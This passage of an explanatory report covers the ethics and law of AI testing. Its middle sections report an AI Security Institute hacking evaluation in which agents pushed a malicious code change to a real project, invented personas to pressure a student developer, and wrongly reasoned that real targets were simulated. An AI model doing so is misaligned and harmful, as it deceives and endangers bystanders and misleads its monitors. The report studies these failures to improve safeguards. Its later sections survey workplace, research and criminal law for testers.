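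The study also does badly on the Belmont conditions for withholding information. It is doubtful that the secrecy as a whole was necessary, and the false identities were not. The risk was probably small for most members, but a real survivor who confided in a false one could be badly hurt on finding out, and nobody screened for such people. The researchers tailored comments to individual members, so they knew which usernames they had targeted and could have debriefed each person by message. The moderators' announcement listed the AI accounts that were still active and invited members to review the accounts' comments, but members had to work out for themselves whether they had talked to one.

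A last defence is that forums already contain undisclosed bots, so the experiment added little to what members face anyway. This shows at most that the extra risk was small. Supporters of the 2020 vaccine proposal made a similar point about volunteers who might have caught the virus regardless, but those volunteers, unlike the forum members, would have agreed to take part.

### The July 2026 incident at the AI Security Institute

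AISI regularly measures how well AI agents can break into simulated computer networks. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in such a network. It deliberately gave them access to the open internet and switched off the filters that normally stop them from helping with hacking. AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, lists 19 actions that went beyond the test and were directed at real people and organisations.

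| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 122 | 10 | 19 |

Most of the 19 actions were part of a single effort. An agent running on Mythos 5 failed to solve the challenge in the intended way and turned to a public software project on GitHub, a website where developers share code. It submitted a harmful change to the project and invented people to vouch for the change and press a real developer to accept it. It also sent messages and files directly to other people. The developer refused the change. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the project's owners had no link to the test. The agent had wrongly assumed that the project was part of the system it was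 meant to attack, according to *Un modelo de Anthropic siguió un ciberataque contra una persona real* (Infobae, 2026).

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the test machines. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within about an hour. But the unsanctioned activity had begun on 25 July, so people outside the test were exposed for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed.

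Mythos 5 went out of bounds in nine runs, about 21% of its total. Those nine runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. The other five models had no such cases in 44 runs combined, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%, and several of those models had only a few runs each.

### The student who raised the alarm

Sinan Can Demir, a 24-year-old computer science student at the University of Texas at Dallas, has given the fullest account of being drawn into an AI test without being asked. Reuters interviewed him and checked his story against archived messages and emails, and Carrier Management (2026) published the report on 20 August. NDTV's *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'* is a longer version.

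More than 20 employers had turned Demir down for summer internships, so he was looking for software projects to help with, hoping to improve his GitHub record. He noticed that a proposed change to a network scanning program contained hidden malicious code, and he posted a warning. The AI agent replied from two accounts, arguing in detail that he was wrong. It used the account that had submitted the change and another in which it posed as an engineer in Germany.

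Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He asked the chatbot Claude to check his reasoning, and then held his ground. Anthropic makes both Claude and Mythos 5, the model behind the replies. The program's creator agreed with Demir and rejected the change "for security reasons". Demir assumed he had caught a human criminal until AISI wrote to tell him that he had been arguing with an AI.

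Reuters could not reach the program's creator, whose side of the story is limited to that public rejection. It is unclear how close they came to accepting the change. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

AISI's investigation found no real-world harm, which seems to mean that no attack led to damage. Demir's experience suggests a wider definition of harm. He spent time on the dispute and doubted himself, and two apparent professionals contradicted him on a site where employers look for evidence of competence. If the creator had believed them, Demir, a student looking for work, would have had a public record of falsely accusing another developer. He seems to have taken the episode well, and came away thinking that AI companies should understand their systems better before improving them further.

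### What the institute owed to people outside the test

AISI had not expected an agent to deceive members of the public, but its duty of care did not depend on its intentions. It had set a hacking task for AI systems that were good at hacking, had a connection to the outside world and were running without their usual filters. Harm to someone else's computer was one of the more obvious risks, even if the way it nearly happened was new.

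AISI says it gave agents internet access so they could download tools and work in conditions like those of a capable human attacker. An internal server stocked with tools would meet much of the first need. Realistic conditions are a better reason, since an agent cut off from the internet may look less dangerous than it is. But AISI says it already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, so it could have limited access in this one too.

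Nobody had built monitoring to watch this evaluation as it ran. It was partly luck that the traffic looked odd enough to set off a general alarm. People could not have read 122 long transcripts as they grew, but software could have stopped a run whenever an agent tried to send anything to an outside person. This rule would have interfered very little with the test, because an agent that only needs to download tools has no reason to write to a stranger.

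In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge without going outside the permitted scope. AISI also hadn't told the agents to avoid deceiving people or acting against targets on the internet, because it wasn't clear that models trained to behave well needed to be told. These faults don't fully explain the agents' behaviour, since in some runs the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly and still went outside the permitted scope.

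AISI's most useful admission is that it had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved. Any laboratory could make this mistake, because a set-up that has repeatedly caused no trouble comes to seem safe, even though it may have been safe only with weaker models. Laboratories can guard against it by requiring a new approval for each new model. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that OpenAI disclosed a security incident on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, and that AISI later compared the two. The disclosure was a warning, and four days is long enough to pause an evaluation, though perhaps not to redesign one.

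No barrier was in the way, so the outcome depended on who happened to be looking. Demir might have been busy that week if one of those 20 employers had hired him. AISI rightly credits human review and good security practice with limiting the damage. But it cannot count these as its own precautions, because the people who took them hadn't agreed to take part and didn't know the precautions were needed.

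In AISI's favour, it found the problem itself and published an account of its own failings a week later. It also said it intended to have METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, carry out an independent review, though the two had not yet settled what the review would cover. An outside review would be valuable because AISI has otherwise had to judge its own conduct. Anthropic explains in its September analysis that it has a separate agreement with METR, which concerns four incidents in evaluations of Anthropic's own models and not the one at AISI.

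### Whether the model heeded evidence that its target was real

On 23 October 2026, AISI and Anthropic each published a study of why Mythos 5 behaved as it did. Both organisations tried to find out whether the model would have stopped if it had understood that its targets were real people.

Anthropic replayed the transcript of the worst case from chosen points and changed the information the model had. The results below come from Infobae's report.

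| Stage | Information added | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Before the attack | A warning that its actions could harm real people | Began the attack in 13% |
| During the attack | None | Stopped in 2% |
| During the attack | Evidence that the developers were real | Stopped in 5% |

An early warning made a large difference, which suggests that AISI's missing instruction mattered. But it would not have been enough, because if ten separate runs reached the same point, each with a 13% chance of starting an attack, the chance of at least one attack would still be about 75%. Once an attack had begun, evidence made almost no difference. Anthropic calls this "momentum" and attributes it to the model's progress notes, which treated the plan as already justified.

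AISI's results are more discouraging. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the evaluation as a simulation so that no outsider was at risk. The model often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that attacking would harm real people. In its reasoning, it often concluded on invalid grounds that the targets were simulated. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*, the attack rate did not fall even when the researchers repeatedly told the model that its target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model never wrongly argued that a simulated target was real, so its mistakes all went in one direction.

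Anthropic found that a warning beforehand helped a lot, while AISI found that information about the target didn't help. Timing may explain the difference, because AISI gave the model a summary of what it had already done, which may have put it closer to the middle of an attack than to the start. The wording also differed, since Anthropic's warning was about harm and AISI's information was about who the target was. The 83% figure doesn't mean that most tests of Mythos 5 would endanger strangers, because those replays began when the real agent was about to attack.

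Other models did better in Anthropic's replays, and three of them began the attack in between 0% and 13% of cases, according to Kumari's *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they could tell they were in a test. The answer matters to bystanders because a model that holds back only when it recognises a test might not hold back when it reaches a real person.

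Järviniemi and colleagues warn that models' invalid justifications could make them harder to monitor. A supervisor who reads an agent's false claim that its target is simulated may relax. Software that protects outsiders should therefore respond to an agent's actions, such as contacting someone, and ignore its stated reasons.

AISI has since stopped allowing open internet access as standard in its hacking tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), and Punto Informatico's *Claude Mythos 5* reports that AISI decided to run future evaluations without it. AISI (2026) describes extensive work on security, isolation and monitoring, and now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. iTnews reports that by August AISI had also scanned about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour it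 might have missed.

Someone still has to check that the connection is closed. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained access to real computer systems, and it later found a fourth. The models had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) places the error in an outside partner's test environment. Before each run, a laboratory could try to reach an outside address from the test machine, which takes a few seconds and doesn't rely on a partner's assurance.

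### Notification and redress

Before it published its report, AISI told GitHub what the agents had done. The two organisations worked together to remove what the agents had left behind and to notify the users the agents had dealt with. AISI also contacted other affected parties. The report doesn't say when any of these contacts took place. The timing matters because a person who has received a harmful file needs to know within hours, a little sooner than someone who was only lied to.

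The incident report contains no apology or offer of compensation, and Reuters' interview with Demir mentions neither. AISI may have apologised to him privately, but it declined to comment to Reuters beyond its report. According to Digi24's *Cum a prins un student un agent AI*, Anthropic referred Reuters to a post saying that the test conditions were "deliberately permissive" and did not represent its production models. That doesn't address the people the agent deceived, though it may reassure Anthropic's customers. The Zurich researchers, who acted on purpose, did apologise in writing, although they defended the experiment in the same email.

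AISI could easily make a public apology. Compensation is more complicated, because most of the people involved lost only some time. But software companies often pay outsiders who report security flaws, through schemes known as bug bounties. AISI could pay Demir on the same basis without first deciding how much he had suffered, since he did unpaid work that it would otherwise have had to pay a monitoring team to do.

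Organisations that run tests should also save a complete copy of the evidence before deleting any of it, and give each person involved the part that concerns them. Removing malicious code and false accounts keeps other users from being harmed or misled, but the people already involved may need the record to understand what happened, clear their names or make a complaint. Reuters had to rely on archived messages to confirm Demir's version of events. If the Zurich comments disappeared along with the accounts, a forum member who had not yet used the moderators' list would have trouble working out which of their conversations had been with an AI.

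A useful notice would tell the person which accounts were false, what they were told that was untrue, what information about them the institution holds and how to have it deleted. It would name someone outside the test team who can answer questions, and offer technical help to anyone who may have opened a harmful file. A member who told a painful story to an invented assault survivor may need counselling more than technical help. The notice should also leave people free to speak publicly. AISI redacted Demir's exchange before disclosing it, which protected his privacy and let him decide whether to come forward.

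No institution will identify everyone its tests reached. Most people who read the Zurich comments never replied, and someone may have ignored a message from one of AISI's agents and thought no more of it. Publishing a complete list of the false account names, including any that a website has already removed, would let these people search their own records. It could also prompt reports of contacts that investigators had missed.

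## What the law requires for employees, contractors, participants and bystanders

A laboratory that publishes the names of its agents' false accounts does so mostly by choice. The law imposes other duties, which vary by country and by whether the person is legally an employee, a research subject or neither.

Suppose a private AI laboratory with no government funding spends four weeks testing an unreleased model. An employee tries to make it produce sexual and violent material, and a worker from a staffing agency labels the results. Two hundred paid volunteers talk to the model every day, and a few also follow its instructions in a biology laboratory. Then one of the model's agents emails a stranger, poses as a colleague and asks for a password. The AI laboratory runs the whole test once in London and once in Boston.

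| Person | London | Boston |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Reasonable protection of physical and mental health | Protection from recognised hazards likely to cause death or serious physical harm |
| Agency worker | Protection from both the agency and the laboratory | Usually the same as the employee, but much less if self-employed |
| Paid volunteer | Protection from risks to health or safety, but probably no compulsory ethics review | Ordinary negligence law, and probably no compulsory ethics review |
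| Stranger | Protection from risks to health or safety | Ordinary negligence law |

### Workplace safety law in Britain

Section 2 of Britain's *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires every employer to ensure the health, safety and welfare at work of all its employees, "so far as is reasonably practicable". British courts excuse an employer from a precaution only if the money, time and trouble it would take are grossly disproportionate to the risk. In a prosecution, the employer has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

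Muting violent videos is free, so a laboratory would have trouble explaining why its testers watched them with the sound on. It could more easily defend not hiring a second reviewer, because that would add a salary and nobody has measured how much harm it would prevent.

Section 3 of the *Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974* requires an employer to run its business so that it doesn't expose people it doesn't employ to risks to their health or safety, again so far as is reasonably practicable. The duty doesn't depend on a contract, so it can cover the agency worker, the volunteers and the stranger. In 1996 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, applied section 3 to the chemical company Associated Octel after a contractor's employee was burned while repairing a tank at its plant. The agency worker in London would not have to prove that the laboratory was the "true employer",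 which the moderators in Nairobi have had to argue.

Section 3 gives the stranger less protection, because losing an afternoon or a password does not necessarily put anyone's health or safety at risk. It is also doubtful that the Act protects people abroad, such as the student in Texas who argued with the AI Security Institute's agent.

Enforcement is uncertain too. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, describes section 3 as very broad and has a policy to guide inspectors' discretion based on its priorities. A laboratory could breach the section without hearing from an inspector. Injured people can't sue for a breach of section 2 or 3 itself, so they have to bring an ordinary negligence claim. A government laboratory has the same duties as a private one, but HSE can only censure it, not prosecute it.

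Under the 1974 Act, personal injury includes damage to a person's mental condition, and HSE expects employers to assess the risk of work-related stress. The laboratory's risk assessment should therefore cover disturbing AI output as well as the centrifuges.

Suing for psychological harm is harder. The employee must prove a recognised psychiatric illness, not just distress. In *Hatton v Sutherland* (2002), the Court of Appeal held that the employer must have been able to foresee psychiatric harm to that particular employee. The court declined to treat any occupation as intrinsically dangerous to mental health, and thought an employer who offered a confidential counselling service was unlikely to be in breach of duty.

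Those guidelines came from cases about ordinary work pressure, and a court might well treat somebody paid to read descriptions of torture differently. The Court of Appeal qualified the point about counselling in a 2007 case against the technology company Intel, because the employee's problem was an excessive workload, which counselling could not reduce. A tester could make the same argument about excessive exposure to such material, particularly after warning a manager in writing.

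### The general duty clause in the United States

The main American workplace safety law is the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. Its general duty clause applies where no specific regulation covers a hazard, and requires employers to keep the workplace "free from recognized hazards", as quoted in Construction Owners' *OSHA Proposal Targets Protections for "Inherently Risky" Jobs* (2026). The clause covers only hazards that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm to the employer's own employees.

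The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which enforces the clause, must show that a hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognised it, that it was likely to kill or seriously injure someone, and that there was a feasible way to reduce it. A month of reading about child abuse does not fit this test as easily as a centrifuge that could shatter, even if the reading leaves the employee unable to sleep.

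The clause doesn't protect the volunteers, the stranger or a genuinely self-employed contractor. OSHA generally regards a staffing agency and the company that uses its workers as jointly responsible for their safety, so the agency worker in Boston would have much the same protection as the employee.

OSHA has proposed to narrow the clause further in *Occupational Safety and Health Standards; Interpretation of the General Duty Clause* (2025). It would stop enforcing the clause against known hazards that are "inherent and inseparable from the core nature" of a professional activity. *OSHA's Deregulatory Agenda Takes Shape*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, traces the idea to a dissent Brett Kavanaugh wrote before he joined the Supreme Court, in a case about a trainer killed by a whale at SeaWorld. Kavanaugh argued that the clause does not authorise OSHA to regulate the normal risks of professional,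 athletic or entertainment work. *Apparent Downward Trend in OSHA Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm Haynes Boone, still describes the rule as a proposal.

An AI company could try to use the rule, since a red-teamer's job is to provoke dangerous output. This would change little for psychological harm, which the clause hardly covers anyway. The argument looks weak for laboratory work, because researchers can usually remove the hazard without abolishing the activity, for example by choosing harmless bacteria or fitting a guard to a machine.

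An injured American employee normally claims workers' compensation, a state insurance scheme that pays without proof of fault but usually bars the employee from suing the employer. States differ on whether it covers a mental illness that did not begin with a physical injury. Massachusetts allows such a claim if events at work were the predominant cause. The employee in Boston might therefore receive compensation for an illness that OSHA could not have required the laboratory to prevent.

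### When a worker may refuse

In Britain, the Employment Rights Act 1996 protects people who leave or refuse to return to a place of work because they reasonably believe they are in serious and imminent danger that they can't avert. An employer may not dismiss an employee for this, no matter how briefly they have worked there. Since 2021 the law has also protected workers who are not employees, such as many agency staff, from being punished for doing so.

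American law gives narrower protection to a worker who acts alone in refusing dangerous work. Under an OSHA regulation, the worker must act in good faith, reasonably fear death or serious injury, and have asked the employer to fix the danger if possible. There must also be no time to get an inspection. A worker punished for refusing has only 30 days to complain to OSHA.

The Supreme Court upheld that regulation in *Whirlpool v. Marshall* (1980). Two maintenance workers had refused to step onto a wire screen high above a factory floor because a colleague had recently fallen through it to his death. Their foreman sent them home without pay for the rest of the shift. A volunteer's supervisor who refused to run an unguarded centrifuge would have a similar case. A tester who felt that another week of violent images would make her ill probably would not, because the harm is psychological and builds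 up slowly. The British wording doesn't limit danger to physical harm, but gradual harm would still be hard to describe as "imminent".

In the United States, two testers who jointly refuse to review abusive images could have a stronger legal position than one who refuses alone. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court sided with seven workers who had walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop, holding that their protection did not depend on whether the decision to walk out was reasonable. The law does not cover supervisors or independent contractors.

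These rights protect testers much less than a contract clause that lets them decline any task without giving a reason. Volunteers already have a similar right, because consent to research normally includes the right to leave.

### When the Common Rule applies

The Common Rule, set out for the US health department in 45 CFR 46, requires ethics review and informed consent for much American research on people. It applies only to projects that are research, involve human subjects and have the necessary connection to the federal government.

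Research means a systematic investigation designed to develop or contribute to generalisable knowledge. The definition of a human subject, as McKee quotes it, covers people whom a researcher studies through intervention or interaction, and also living people whose identifiable private information a researcher obtains, uses, studies, analyses or generates. Someone can therefore be a human subject without ever meeting or messaging the researcher.

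The volunteers in the invented test clearly meet the definition, since the laboratory measures how the model affects them. The employee probably doesn't, unless the laboratory also studies her reactions. The stranger is harder to classify because the agent interacted with him, but the researchers did not intend to learn anything about him. If they later analysed his reply to see how persuasive the agent was, he would more plausibly count as a subject.

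None of this triggers the Common Rule by itself, because the rule covers only research that a participating federal agency conducts or supports. McKee notes that nearly all American universities also apply it to their other research. A private laboratory does not have to follow it unless the laboratory has promised to, works with an institution that has, or operates in a state with its own law. Maryland, for example, requires all research on people to follow the federal rules, whoever pays for it, so moving the hypothetical test from Boston to Baltimore could make ethics review compulsory.

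Companies also sometimes argue that their work is not research because they want to improve a product rather than contribute to general knowledge. McKee responds that research can have other aims, such as understanding the process behind an effect. McKee also argues that many AI companies claim a much broader purpose than improving products, such as making AI that benefits humanity, so they can hardly describe their human studies as routine product work. The second point is a fair criticism of the companies, but a mission statement would not turn every product test into research under the regulations.

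In a 2014 paper, researchers at Facebook and Cornell University described changing the emotional tone of users' news feeds to see whether emotions spread through the network. According to McKee, they argued that users had consented by accepting Facebook's data policy, which mentioned "research". By that standard, the laboratory could treat anyone who had ever clicked "agree" on its chatbot as a willing participant in an experiment.

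British statutes require ethics review only for particular kinds of research, such as trials of medicines and studies of adults who can't consent for themselves. A study in which volunteers talk to a chatbot for a month normally isn't covered. Universities and funders usually insist on review, but a company that pays for its own study can skip it. The company still owes the volunteers its section 3 duty and must handle their transcripts lawfully. It also can't use a consent form to escape liability for death or personal injury caused by its negligence.

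The Common Rule forbids consent forms that waive a participant's legal rights or release the institution from liability for negligence. For studies with more than minimal risk, the form must explain whether any compensation or medical treatment is available after an injury. But the institution may write that it offers none, so a study can follow the rule and still leave an injured volunteer to pay for treatment or sue.

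### The exemption for benign behavioural interventions

The Common Rule exempts some studies from most of its requirements, including studies of benign behavioural interventions on adults who agree in advance. For this exemption, researchers may collect information only through spoken or written responses or audiovisual recording. The intervention must be brief, harmless, painless, not physically invasive and unlikely to cause significant lasting harm. Researchers must also have no reason to think that participants will find it offensive or embarrassing, and must meet conditions on privacy.

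A study that involves deception qualifies for the exemption only if participants agree beforehand to be unaware of, or misled about, its nature or purpose. The Zurich experiment on Reddit would have failed this condition because its subjects had not agreed to anything.

If the Common Rule applied to the invented test, a single 15-minute conversation about housing policy would probably qualify for the exemption. Four weeks of daily conversation is not brief, and the researchers already have evidence from earlier trials that some people become attached. Asking volunteers to provoke racist abuse would probably not qualify because the output is offensive. The biology tasks would not qualify either, because the researchers examine what participants produce in the laboratory and the work is physically hazardous.

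A study of harm is hard to describe as "harmless". If researchers run an experiment because they suspect that a chatbot makes people dependent, they can't also be confident that the experiment is harmless, so they should send it for review.

### What AI researchers report about consent and pay

McKee's survey covered 9,556 papers from the AI conferences AAAI (2021 to 2023) and NeurIPS (2021 and 2022), of which 838, or 8.8%, had collected original data from people. The latest version breaks down what those papers reported by conference:

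| Conference | Ethics review | Consent | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 53.6% | 43.8% | 33.6% |
| AAAI | 9.9% | 2.6% | 19.5% |
| Both | 25.8% | 17.5% | 24.6% |

The percentages imply that about 530 of the 838 papers came from AAAI. Only around 14 of those reported that anyone had consented. (The paper's abstract puts all three combined figures below one in four, which is slightly wrong for ethics review.)

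These figures are weaker evidence of lawbreaking than they appear to be. The search counted annotators as participants, but Kaushik and colleagues argue that many people who label data are not human subjects under the Common Rule. Many of the studies may also have had no federal funding or come from other countries. NeurIPS asks researchers about ethics review and pay in its submission checklist, which may partly explain its lead.

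McKee describes the survey as exploratory. Spot checks removed a few papers that the language model had wrongly included, but they can't show how many it missed. The survey also ends before most of the AI studies that worry people today.

### When testing is itself a crime

An employee who tests whether a model will produce sexual images of children may commit a serious offence if it does. The UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is illegal in Britain, even when AI generates them.

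Good intentions offer limited help under the Protection of Children Act 1978. A "legitimate reason" can excuse showing an indecent image of a child, or possessing one in order to show it, but not making one, and prompting an image generator may well count as making. A separate defence covers making an image when this is necessary to prevent or investigate crime. A company that relied on it would risk a court deciding that its product testing wasn't necessary for that purpose.

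The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) accepts that the law blocks companies from testing whether a technology can produce prohibited material, or exposes them to significant legal risk if they do. Developers therefore can't check when their safeguards fail. Parliament responded with section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which allows the Secretary of State to make regulations creating defences for people whom the government has authorised to run these tests.

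Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* came into force on 29 June 2026, two months after the Act passed, under the timetable in section 255. The section only creates a power to make regulations, so a tester is not protected until Parliament has approved the regulations and the government has authorised that tester. In the Lords debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister promised strict mandatory safeguards.

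The government first planned a narrower power over image generators. The new version would also cover extreme pornography, intimate images created or shared without consent, and text such as advice on grooming children, according to *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025). The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that technology companies and child-safety charities could become authorised testers.

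Authorisation will bring its own risks, because regulations may impose fees and conditions, and may make it a crime, punishable by a fine, to break the conditions. The agency worker should check that the authorisation covers contractors before opening any files. Section 111 doesn't mention testers' health, but the conditions it lets the government attach to an authorisation could easily include daily exposure limits, independent counselling and a right to decline. The government will already be deciding who may do this work, so regulating only the security of the files would be a missed opportunity.

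American federal law gives one narrow defence to people who find that they possess such images. It applies to someone who has fewer than three, promptly destroys them or reports them to the police, and lets nobody else see them. A red team that generates four images, or saves two for a colleague to score, is not covered. A company in Boston should take specialist legal advice before testing. It should also avoid generating images at all if it can test the safeguards another way, for example by checking whether the model refuses before an image appears.

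### Weapons, hacking and safe harbours

Authorisation under section 111 would protect testers only against the offences listed in section 112, which concern sexual, indecent and obscene material. The list omits section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it an offence to collect or possess information likely to be useful to a terrorist. A tester who saves a model's instructions for preparing anthrax could be committing this offence. Section 58 allows a defence of reasonable excuse, which expressly includes academic research and journalism. Testing for a company might also qualify, but written instructions and secure storage would make the excuse much easier to prove.

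Hacking tests raise a similar problem because Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 bans unauthorised access to computers, even by researchers who mean to report the weaknesses they find. In 2025 the security minister said the government was considering a defence for researchers who met certain safeguards, according to the CyberUp Campaign's *Security Minister*. The campaign, which had lobbied for the change, called this a major breakthrough. Until Parliament enacts such a defence, testers could still be prosecuted.

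Since 2022, the US Department of Justice has told its prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a company from suing. It also concerns security flaws, so it may not help someone testing whether a chatbot gives racist advice.

*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes a wider protection, called a safe harbour. AI companies would promise not to sue good-faith researchers who follow agreed rules and disclose problems responsibly, and not to close their accounts for breaking terms of use. This would help outside testers most, because employees already have the company's permission. But a company can give up only its own claims, so it can't authorise a crime or consent on behalf of a stranger whose computer an AI agent attacks.

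The stranger in the invented test may struggle to hold anyone responsible. Hacking and fraud offences usually require a person to have acted knowingly or dishonestly, and nobody at the laboratory meant the agent to email him. He could sue for negligence if he suffered a loss, but courts in both countries restrict claims for purely financial loss or distress. If he recognised the trick and deleted the message, he probably has no claim.

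### Frontier AI laws and whistleblowers

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. It also protects some employees who report dangers. It doesn't limit testers' exposure, require counselling or regulate consent in uplift studies.

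The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a violation of the Act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, which the Act defines as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A red-teamer could therefore report that a model helps people make a biological weapon, but not that six of her colleagues have symptoms of trauma. The protection does not cover contractors or volunteers, and it may not cover an employee in Boston.

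British law is more useful for complaints about working conditions, although Britain has no frontier AI statute. The Employment Rights Act 1996 protects workers, including many agency workers, who properly report a danger to anyone's health or safety if they reasonably believe that doing so is in the public interest. A confidentiality agreement can't override this protection. The employee and the agency worker in London could therefore report an exposure problem to HSE even if their contracts forbid them to discuss the model. The paid volunteers probably wouldn't count as workers, so the laboratory should promise them equivalent protection in their consent forms.

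The European Union's AI Act relies on a whistleblower directive that protects self-employed people and volunteers in a work-related setting when they report breaches of EU law, but not poor working conditions in general. The AI Act also requires companies to get informed consent from most people on whom they test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions. This comes closer to protecting participants than anything in the Californian law. But the high-risk category depends on what a system is for, such as choosing job applicants, not on how capable the underlying model is, so a test of an unreleased general-purpose model may fall outside the consent requirement.
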